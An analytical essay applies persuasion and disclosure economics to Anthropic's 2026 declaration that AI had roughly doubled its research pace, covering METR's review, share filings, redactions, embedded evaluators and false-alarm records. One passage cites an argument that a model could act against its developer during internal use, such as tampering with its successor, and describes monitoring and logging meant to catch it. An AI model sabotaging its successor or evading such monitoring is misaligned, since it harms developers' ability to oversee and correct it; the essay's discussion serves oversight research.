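Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this.

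Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August assessed the company's models as of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security parts of the report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored too close to the maximum for these tests to measure further improvement, so the company had to rely more on measures of the pace of progress.

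Those measures were close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private one that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

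The table shows how much the public wording left out. It assumes that estimates of this kind have a standard error of 0.3 and gives the probability a reader should assign to the pace having actually doubled.

| What the reader hears | Chance that the pace has doubled |
|---|---|
| "The estimate is 1.5" | 5% |
| "The estimate is below 2" | 12% |
| "The estimate is 1.97, but probably 0.1 too high" | 33% |
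| "The estimate is 1.97" | 46% |

The second row assumes that all estimates between 1 and 2 are equally likely. An audience with an action threshold of 0.25 would stay calm if it heard only that the estimate was below 2, but would act if it heard the actual number. A warner who prefers calm gives the same all-clear for comfortable and worrying readings, because including the comfortable readings makes the all-clear believable. Anthropic's sentence also covered both kinds of reading, whatever the reason for it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

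Anthropic's sentence was also true as far as anyone could tell. The question in the policy has a yes-or-no answer, and most of the relevant researchers at METR gave the same answer for July as Anthropic did.

### The share filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, began the process of selling shares to the public for the first time. The company amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what the three versions tell investors about the threshold:

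| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeded it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

According to Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, the November 2 version also said that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

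The law gives a company a reason to be more forthcoming in a share filing than in a safety report. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a registration statement left out. Fear of blame for a false alarm raises a warner's threshold, but fear of blame for a missing alarm lowers it. If a missed hazard brings the warner blame worth M, it should sound the alarm when the probability is at least

C / (L + M).

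With the town's costs of 25 and 100, blame worth 100 halves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125. So part of the change between August and November may come from the kind of document Anthropic was writing rather than from new evidence.

### METR's assessment

Three days after the first amendment, METR published two documents. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

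METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement, a combined score across many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

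METR also tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

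Readers could check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether any of them depended on the redacted evidence.

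### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued the next day that the threshold had already been met. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She argued that progress over the past year had been about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. The policy's threshold is a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, so she concluded that both conditions hold.

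Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Discovering them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so finding algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher now works as if sped up tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. She writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

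The weakest part of her case is the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. If that fastest pace was 20% above the average, METR's 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, unlike much real research.

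These objections apply to a doubling that Anthropic has observed, but Cotra's argument is stronger for a doubling that Anthropic expects. A company whose pace is 1.6 and rising, with no apparent bottleneck, has good reason to expect 2. By the same logic, Anthropic might have declared the threshold met in August, when its private estimate was just below 2. The August case differs because the policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and Anthropic was then fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up. But it also believed that its models had been a key factor in keeping the pace high since then, so this was a close call too.

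Cotra's view of the pace in the autumn doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging the models of 15 July.

### The alarm

On 9 November Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

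The next day, in the second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. The research behind a benchmark score is finished before the score appears, so a company that waits for scores to show faster progress will sound the alarm too late.

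The two statements are consistent, because the policy allows the threshold to be met before any single model has crossed it. But few people would have learned this from Anthropic. Zinner found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, and the filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Most people who heard anything heard METR's figure instead, from news stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

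### Strategy or honest uncertainty

In the persuasion model, the warner commits to a rule and can't distort the evidence, and the audience knows both. Anthropic published its rule, but it also took the measurements, revised the rule twice in 2026 and decided which evidence the public could see. Under the model, that much freedom should make Anthropic's alarms close to cheap talk.

Three of Anthropic's actions fit a company that preferred not to sound the alarm. It narrowed the rule in July, and in August it described a reading of about 1.97 as less than 2. It sounded the alarm only after METR had published an estimate of about 2, when staying silent would have been harder to defend.

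Other facts are hard to explain as an effort to keep people calm. Anthropic gave METR the private report, in which it admitted that the factor might exceed 2, and let METR publish its disagreement. After METR's review, Anthropic could have kept saying that no current model exceeded the threshold, and its own system card would have supported that. Instead it sounded the alarm based on what it expected, using the part of the rule that calls for the earlier alarm.

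The timing fits honest uncertainty well. When the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the margin of error runs from well below it to well above it, careful people will disagree, and the answer can change within weeks without anyone having lied. Uncertainty doesn't excuse the August wording, though, because it is a reason to publish the estimate and its range. Since Anthropic published a factor of 2 as its threshold, it's hard to see how the number 1.97 could have helped a rival more than "less than 2" did.

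The redactions may be justified, since evidence about how AI speeds up research could help other developers, and the audience would then have reason to want it kept secret. But a company hiding bad news would give the same explanation. The audience can only rely on METR, which saw the evidence and could at least report that Anthropic had withheld it.

Anthropic may also have had a motive to sound the alarm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believes this would see meeting the threshold as good news.

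How much an audience should learn from the alarm depends on which motive was stronger. Suppose that after METR's report a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the threshold has been met. If Anthropic prefers calm, it might announce that the threshold has been met 70% of the time when it has and 20% when it hasn't. The announcement then raises the reader's estimate to 84%. If Anthropic also wants to impress investors, it might make the announcement 90% of the time when the threshold has been met and 60% when it hasn't, and the estimate rises only to 69%.

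### What the alarm changed

The alarm put few new obligations on Anthropic. Under the policy, it plans to pursue ambitious security research at this threshold, keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also plans to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic reached that last goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, five weeks before the alarm, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

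Some of the stronger commitments depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. One is the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic declared that its pace of progress had met the threshold but that no current model had, so it sounded the alarm without clearly triggering that duty. Its promise to delay development if it is well ahead of its rivals is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". Whether that promise now applies depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how close its rivals are. In the November 10 filing, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

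Investors learned of the threshold before the company had set a share price, and the October filing left the price blank. Yang Liang describes the news as both good and bad for investors, since it is evidence of a technical lead but could also bring safety constraints that slow sales.

The alarm could increase the hazard through its effect on rival developers. A rival that hears that AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic may decide to automate its own research faster, whereas a town that hears an alarm takes shelter. Redacting the methods doesn't prevent this, because the main incentive is the news that they work.

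The filing gave governments little to act on, since Anthropic didn't publish its forecasts or ask for any particular response in it. Anthropic was already working on a request, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development in its roadmap of 19 October. At the end of November, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

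One of those steps, pausing the general release of new advanced models, was expensive. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic did this so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Its policy didn't clearly require the pause, although since April it has included a statement that the company might pause even when none of its conditions for delay apply. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the share filing as ruling out most such steps unless the whole industry took them too.

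Because the pause costs Anthropic sales, it is better evidence of real concern than a paragraph in a filing. But the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic's own researchers use, and a pause in general release doesn't stop them from using new ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company already had an internal model in August that appeared more powerful than its best public one. It had no plans to release that model and wasn't slowing its overall AI development.

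## Several warners addressing one audience

Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold five days after METR published an estimate that suggested the same. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, a group of campaigners called the company unsafe. Nearly all the models so far have a single warner, but real audiences often hear several who want different things. Economists have worked out when hearing several warners leaves an audience better informed.

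### Two warners who want opposite things

Suppose the town has two warners with perfect instruments. One wants people to shelter as often as possible, and the other as rarely as possible. The town still has a prior of 0.10 and an action threshold of 0.25. Each warner can run any test, and the town sees every result.

Alone, the warner who wants action would sound 400 alarms in 1,000 periods. The one who wants calm would say nothing, because the town stays at home by default. Either way, the town's average cost is 10 per period. With both at work, the town learns the truth every time, and its cost falls to 2.5. This happens because one of the warners can gain by adding a test whenever the evidence leaves the town uncertain:

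| Town's belief | What the town does | Who gains by adding a test | Chance that the best extra test changes what the town does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Stays at home | Warner who wants action | 40% |
| 0.20 | Stays at home | Warner who wants action | 80% |
| 0.25 | Shelters | Warner who wants calm | Nearly 100% |
| 0.60 | Shelters | Warner who wants calm | 53% |
| 0 or 1 | Whatever is right | Nobody | 0% |

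When the town's belief that the hazard is coming is 0.20, the warner who wants action can add a test that either raises it to 0.25 or lowers it to 0. The two results must average 0.20, so the belief rises 80% of the time. At 0.60, the warner who wants calm can add a test that either proves the hazard is coming or lowers the belief to just under 0.25. This test lowers the belief 53% of the time. Neither warner can withdraw evidence that the other has published, so the testing can stop only when the town is certain.

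Either warner could publish everything, and the town would then shelter in exactly 10% of periods. Neither warner will accept a worse result than that, and because one's gain is the other's loss, neither can get a better one.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove the general result and apply it to the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor alone gets 60% of defendants convicted. A defence lawyer alone would gather no evidence, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both gather evidence, the judge learns the truth and convicts the 30% who are guilty.

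Opponents may both want to keep the same information secret. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a confessed terrorist whose trial depends on whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. The opposing lawyers want different verdicts, but neither wants terrorists to learn how the CIA interrogates people. The court learns the truth if the lawyers care little about this secrecy, nothing if they care a great deal, and part of the truth in between. At one intermediate level of concern, the lawyers may stop revealing information once the court is 75% sure that the confession was legal or 75% sure that it was not.

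### Warners who want the same thing

Two warners who both want action need not reveal more than one would. Suppose both run the same test, which sounds 400 alarms in 1,000 periods. After silence, the town is certain that it is safe, so no further test can change its mind. After an alarm, the town already does what both warners want. Neither warner gains by revealing more, and the town still pays 10 per period.

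Full disclosure is also stable here, since neither warner can undo what the other has revealed. But both warners would then get people to shelter in only 10% of periods, and Gentzkow and Kamenica consider this prediction unappealing. They show that the range of stable outcomes shrinks towards full disclosure as two warners' aims diverge.

If the warners run separate tests, each can make the town respond less often to the other's alarms. Suppose each test gives a false alarm in a third of safe periods, independently of the other. Both alarms then sound before every hazard but in only one safe period in nine. The town ignores any alarm that the other warner doesn't confirm, so it shelters in 20% of periods instead of the 40% it would with one warner.

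The warners can recover their influence by each sounding false alarms in 58% of safe periods. Both alarms then sound together in a third of safe periods, and hearing both raises the town's belief in danger to 0.25. Either alarm considered alone would raise it only to 0.16. The two alarms together are therefore only as strong evidence as one alarm from a sole warner, and a town that treated the second as strong confirmation would overestimate the danger.

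### What full disclosure depends on

According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), adding warners has an ambiguous effect in general. Competition reliably helps only if each warner can add any further evidence it likes, whatever the others publish. Their 2016 paper says this requires that tests are free and open to every warner, that a warner can match its test to another's, that nobody starts with private information, and that the audience takes in everything without effort.

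Some of these conditions matter less when the warners are direct opponents. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, consider lobbyists on opposite sides of a climate bill who commission separate reports. The politician learns the truth even though the reports are independent. A version of this result holds even if each lobbyist can choose only how many times to repeat one kind of study. But if the choice of studies is very limited, competition can leave the politician knowing less. And if the warner who wants calm can't test anything, the town again gets 400 alarms.

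Warners who can each reveal only their own quality, such as firms competing for a customer, disclose more as their number grows. According to *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many competitors.

Costs can make an extra warner harmful instead of helpful. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study warners who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Publishing may be expensive because it requires lawyers or gives away secrets. Hiding may be expensive because an auditor or whistleblower might expose it. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

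Suppose a company that prefers calm estimates from its evidence that the probability of danger is 0.10. If it stays silent, the audience assumes 0.20. Publishing would lower the audience's estimate by 0.10, so the company publishes if doing so costs it the equivalent of a 0.08 reduction. Now suppose a government institute also has evidence. The company trusts its own reading, so it expects the institute to move the audience's estimate closer to 0.10 anyway, say to 0.15. Publishing would then lower the estimate by only another 0.05, so the company stays silent.

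The effect reverses when the 0.08 penalty is for hiding evidence. Suppose the company's evidence puts the danger at 0.30, and silence again leaves the audience's estimate at 0.20. Alone, the company hides the evidence, because the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty. If it expects the institute to raise the audience's estimate to 0.25, hiding gains only 0.05, so the company publishes.

Kartik and colleagues prove that an audience always gains from another warner when hiding evidence is costly, but can end up worse off when publishing it is costly, even if the two warners want opposite things. When gathering evidence is costly, an audience may also do better to consult one biased expert than several, according to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*.

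Each warner also has to fix its rule before seeing what the others have done. Suppose people prepare for a hazard if its probability is at least 1/3 and evacuate if it is at least 2/3. An official wants them to prepare but dreads an evacuation, while hotel owners want them to do neither. If both sides choose their tests at the same time, people learn the truth, because at any uncertain belief one side gains by adding a test.

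If the official speaks first and the hotel owners can respond, the official says nothing and the town learns nothing. A warning that got people to prepare would lead the owners to publish another test. That test would nearly always bring the town's belief back to just under 1/3, but it would occasionally prove that the hazard was coming, and people would evacuate. The official prefers staying silent to risking an evacuation.

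*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) shows that warners who speak in turn never reveal more than they would if they spoke at the same time. Adding a warner who speaks first can't reduce what the audience learns, but adding one later can. When two warners are direct opponents and the audience has a single yes-or-no choice, the order makes no difference, so the town with two warners would still learn everything. In the laboratory, *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) found that two rival senders speaking in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

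The audience also has to hear every warner. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, no warner can obscure another's information, so the worst a warner can do is add nothing. If half the town listened only to the warner who wants action and half only to the one who wants calm, each half would face a single warner and lose 10 per period.

Gentzkow and Kamenica get the same results without a binding promise. Each warner can see its own findings privately and decide what to pass on, provided the audience knows which tests the warners ran and can verify whatever they publish. Without verification, one warner would always report danger and the other would always deny it, so the audience would learn nothing from either.

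### The argument about AI as a contest

In late 2026 the main parties to the public argument about AI risk differ in what they want and in what they can show:

| Party | Stated aim | Evidence it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The benefits of AI, with the risks kept small | Tests of unreleased models, training records, data on their own research |
| Safety campaigners | Slower development, or a halt | Tests of released models, expert opinion, leaks |
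| Sceptics | Less alarm about future AI | Tests of released models, past warnings that came to nothing |
| Government institutes | Independent advice to ministers | Tests of released models and any others that developers share, official knowledge of weapons |
| Outside evaluators | Accurate public assessments | Tests of released models, and inside evidence if a developer allows it |

Developers don't clearly belong to either side. In his November essay, Amodei says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to steer safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. A company in this position wants the public to be alarmed about AI in general but not about its own models.

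Competition between warners works best when anyone can obtain the evidence. Once a model is on sale, a campaigner who thinks it is dangerous and a sceptic who disagrees can both test it, so a misleading claim about what it can do is unlikely to last long.

Much of the decisive evidence isn't available in this way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses some of the most severe risks. A model could act against its developer while only staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Campaigners and sceptics can't examine the model's internal use or these procedures, so the developer is almost the only warner on these points.

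Rivalry between developers helps only a little. There are only a few of them, and each can test its own unreleased models but not the others', like the firms that compete for a customer. They also resemble the lawyers in the terrorist's trial, because they and many of their critics want to keep dangerous details from people who would misuse them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for not publishing everything, along with the commercial sensitivity of information about computing power and training.

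Publishing can hurt a developer by revealing secrets of this kind, and Kartik and colleagues find that extra warners can backfire when disclosure hurts the warner. For example, a developer might publish less about a model if it expects a government institute to report on it anyway. Penalties for hiding evidence encourage developers to publish, but only if they are large enough to matter. The maximum fine under California's law on AI frameworks is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the $16.8 billion Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026.

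### Are developers' warnings marketing?

A warning that AI could become dangerously capable is also a claim that it is very capable, which may attract customers and investors. Critics therefore dismiss developers' warnings as marketing, or as a bid for rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy gives the charge some support. He writes that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He has seen similar effects among customers and in the media. He presents this as a way to get rivals to copy good practices, but it also means that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while it seeks a safety agreement with China.

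The marketing theory fits Anthropic's share filing less well. If danger helped sell shares, the company would have stressed it to investors. Mowshowitz finds that the October version played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly. Not all of Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic either. One is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and Mowshowitz thinks such automation is the core of the company's business plan. However, a limit on everyone would help whichever company was ahead to stay there.

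Even if the charge is right, it only makes the warnings uninformative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. If warnings bring in business, a developer might issue one 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 80% of the time when it isn't. Hearing a warning then raises the reader's estimate to 22%. If the developer always warned, the estimate would stay at 20%, and the reader would still have no reason to lower it.

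A warning that loses the developer money is much better evidence. If the developer would issue such a warning 50% of the time when the danger is serious and 10% of the time when it isn't, the estimated probability of serious danger rises to 56%. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much, but they can see some of the choices, such as the pause in general releases. But that pause would have cost the company less than it seemed to if it also earned goodwill before the share sale.

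Agreement from people with nothing to sell also counts against the marketing theory. A statement organised in November 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is an awkward example. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

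The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Agreement between such opponents about the danger would be strong evidence, but the statement is mainly about Anthropic. A safety researcher might sign because they think the danger is real and the company is adding to it, while an enthusiast might sign because the company's warnings seem hypocritical. The number of signatures also adds less than it might appear to, since most signers have seen only the public evidence. The statement at least shows that people who take the danger seriously aren't just repeating Anthropic's advertising.

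### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, in Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does.

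In the theory, embedding an evaluator adds a warner who can run tests that only the developer could run before. Suppose again that the audience's prior is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.25, and that a developer who prefers calm clears every safe model and half of the dangerous ones. The evaluator examines a random sample of the cleared models and exposes every dangerous one in the sample.

| Share of cleared models examined | Audience's cost if it knows which ones | Audience's cost if it doesn't |
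|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 25 |
| 80% | 13 | 16 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

The audience gains nothing from an evaluator who examines half the cleared models without saying which. The audience takes the lack of an objection as a good sign, and the developer exploits this by clearing every dangerous model. The evaluator catches half of them, and the audience is left with as many missed dangers as before. If the evaluator publishes a list of the models it examined, the audience trusts the others no more than it would without an evaluator, and the developer can't exploit the evaluator's reputation.

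Evaluators should therefore report what they looked at as well as what they concluded. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss after the company's redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or refute each one, and report publicly. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

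The evaluator's motives matter too, because a second warner who wants what the developer wants may reveal nothing more. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably bar auditors with such ties.

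METR has nevertheless publicly questioned two of Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator that simply wanted to please the company wouldn't have done. Anthropic's power to end METR's access is the more serious problem. An evaluator that fears losing access has a reason not to publish bad news, and that reason is strongest when the news is worst. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that reason. Amodei's proposed legislation includes embedded evaluators, but for now Anthropic grants the access voluntarily.

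## What a record of alarms reveals about the warner

Few people have the access of an embedded evaluator. Everyone else has to judge a warner by its alarms and what followed them, and they usually use the false-alarm ratio. Suppose that in the town, where a hazard strikes in one period out of ten, 75% of the alarms have been false.

### Three readings of one ratio

That ratio could come from three very different warners.

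The worried warner has good instruments and thinks missing a hazard is far worse than raising a false alarm, so it warns even on faint signs. The persuader has perfect instruments and wants as much protective action as possible. It knows the town acts at a probability of 0.25, so it adds false alarms until only a quarter of its alarms are correct. The limited warner has a crude instrument that either gives a signal or doesn't, and it sounds the alarm whenever there is a signal.

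Over 1,000 periods with 100 hazards, their records might look like this:

| | Worried warner | Persuader | Limited warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 360 | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 270 | 300 | 150 |
| False-alarm ratio | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Hazards missed | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Lowest probability that triggers an alarm | 7.5% | 0% | 25% |

The town's average cost is 10 per period with any of these warners, the same as with no warner, because an alarm that is right a quarter of the time leaves the town just willing to act. The town can therefore learn from the ratio how far to trust an alarm, but not how to get better ones. The worried warner sees strong signs in 120 periods, 72 of which are dangerous. If it told the town which alarms rested on strong signs, the town could ignore the others and lower its cost to 5.8. The persuader could lower the town's cost to 2.5 by being honest. The limited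 warner has nothing more to tell, so the town would have to buy it a better instrument to get better alarms.

The false-alarm ratio also depends on what counts as a hazard. In *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies*, Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues (2025) examined the 89 tornado emergencies that US forecasters issued from 2014 to 2023. The ratio was 0.03 if any tornado counted as a hit, 0.30 if the tornado had to reach at least category 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale, and 0.69 if it had to reach category 4. Emergencies are meant to warn of catastrophic damage, so 0.03 understates the forecasters' false alarms and 0.69 may overstate them.

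### The marginal alarm

A warner's values show in the least convincing evidence on which it will still sound the alarm. Suppose it lowers its cutoff, t, very slightly. Its hit rate rises by a small amount ΔH and its false-alarm rate by ΔF. With a prior of p, the extra alarms are correct in a share pΔH of all periods and false in a share (1 − p)ΔF. All of these alarms come from evidence right at the cutoff, so their odds of being correct are t/(1 − t). Rearranging gives

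ΔH/ΔF = [(1 − p)/p] × [t/(1 − t)].

The left-hand side is the slope of the curve that plots the hit rate a warner can achieve against the false-alarm rate it accepts. With a prior of 0.10, a slope of 3 means that 9 × t/(1 − t) = 3, so the cutoff t is 0.25.

All three warners have a hit rate three times their false-alarm rate. Putting that 3 into the formula gives 0.25, the accuracy of their average alarm, but the cutoff depends on their marginal alarms. The worried warner sees faint signs in 240 periods, 18 of them dangerous. Warning on these signs adds 0.18 to its hit rate and 0.25 to its false-alarm rate, a slope of about 0.73, which gives a cutoff of 0.075. This warner accepts about 12 false alarms to catch one more hazard. The persuader's extra alarms catch nothing, so its slope and cutoff are both zero. The forecast example showed the same gap between average and cutoff, since the forecasts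 behind the alarms averaged 0.75 but started at 0.5.

An outsider usually sees only one point on the curve relating hits to false alarms, but needs at least two to estimate its slope. An agency with graded alerts provides enough points if it publishes hits and false alarms for each level. Otherwise, the outsider has to assume a shape for the curve or wait until the warner changes its cutoff while its instruments stay the same.

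### Recovering a forecaster's preferences

Economists have met the same problem with professional forecasters. A forecaster who always guesses too low may be incompetent, or may think it worse to guess too high. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom guessed too low on average. Nearly 30% of the forecasters failed the standard test of rationality, which assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. When the test allowed errors in one direction to be worse, a modest difference was enough to bring the failure rate down to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce.

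This doesn't prove that the forecasters were rational. Many had made only a few dozen forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues warn that their test is probably weak with so little data. They also show that a forecaster who uses information badly can pass the standard test if the resulting errors cancel out the effect of asymmetric losses.

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) start from a family of possible preferences and look for those that would make the observed forecasts rational. The method does not require seeing the forecaster's model. They apply it to budget-deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD.

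An alarm is a forecast with only two values, so inferring the warner's preferences from a record of alarms is simpler but less informative. *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* (Lieli and Stinchcombe, 2012) shows that yes-or-no forecasts can reveal only the forecaster's cutoff, and that only cases near the cutoff help to locate it. A warner who sounds the alarm a hundred times at a probability of 0.9 and stays silent a hundred times at 0.01 could have a cutoff anywhere in between.

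Lieli and Stinchcombe also derive limits that an outsider can place on the cutoff t without seeing the warner's probabilities. Suppose alarms sound in a share Q of periods and hazards strike in a share p. The hazard's probability is at least t whenever an alarm sounds, so periods with both an alarm and a hazard must make up at least a share Qt of the total. That share can't exceed p, so t is at most p/Q. The same reasoning about the silent periods shows that t is at least (p − Q)/(1 − Q).

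If hazards strike in 10% of periods and a warner sounds the alarm in 40%, its cutoff is at most 0.25. If the same warner sounds the alarm in half the periods of a stormy season, when hazards strike in 60%, its cutoff is at least 0.20. An outsider can combine the two seasons to place the cutoff between 0.20 and 0.25 without matching any alarm to its outcome.

These limits assume that the warner has a fixed cutoff, so if they conflict, it doesn't have one. In a season with a prior of 0.30, the town shelters by default and the persuader has no reason to say anything. If it stays silent all season, the formula puts its cutoff at 0.30 or higher, but its alarms in the quiet season put it at 0.25 or lower. A warner that goes quiet when the hazard becomes common and the public is already taking precautions is behaving like a persuader.

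### What tornado warnings show

Brooks and Correia call their study of US tornado warnings archaeology because they use the warnings to infer what the weather service "implicitly values". They assume that the evidence for a tornado can be summed up in one score. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher scores than storms that don't, and both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the two peaks measures the quality of the science, and the score at which forecasters warn is their cutoff.

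This approach separates changes that the false-alarm ratio mixes together. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* describes an earlier study in which Brooks found that the hit rate rose from about 0.30 in 1986 to 0.75 in 2002, while the false-alarm ratio didn't change significantly. The ratio alone would not have shown this improvement, which Brooks and Correia attribute mostly to better science, probably new radar, in the early 1990s and to a lower cutoff in the late 1990s.

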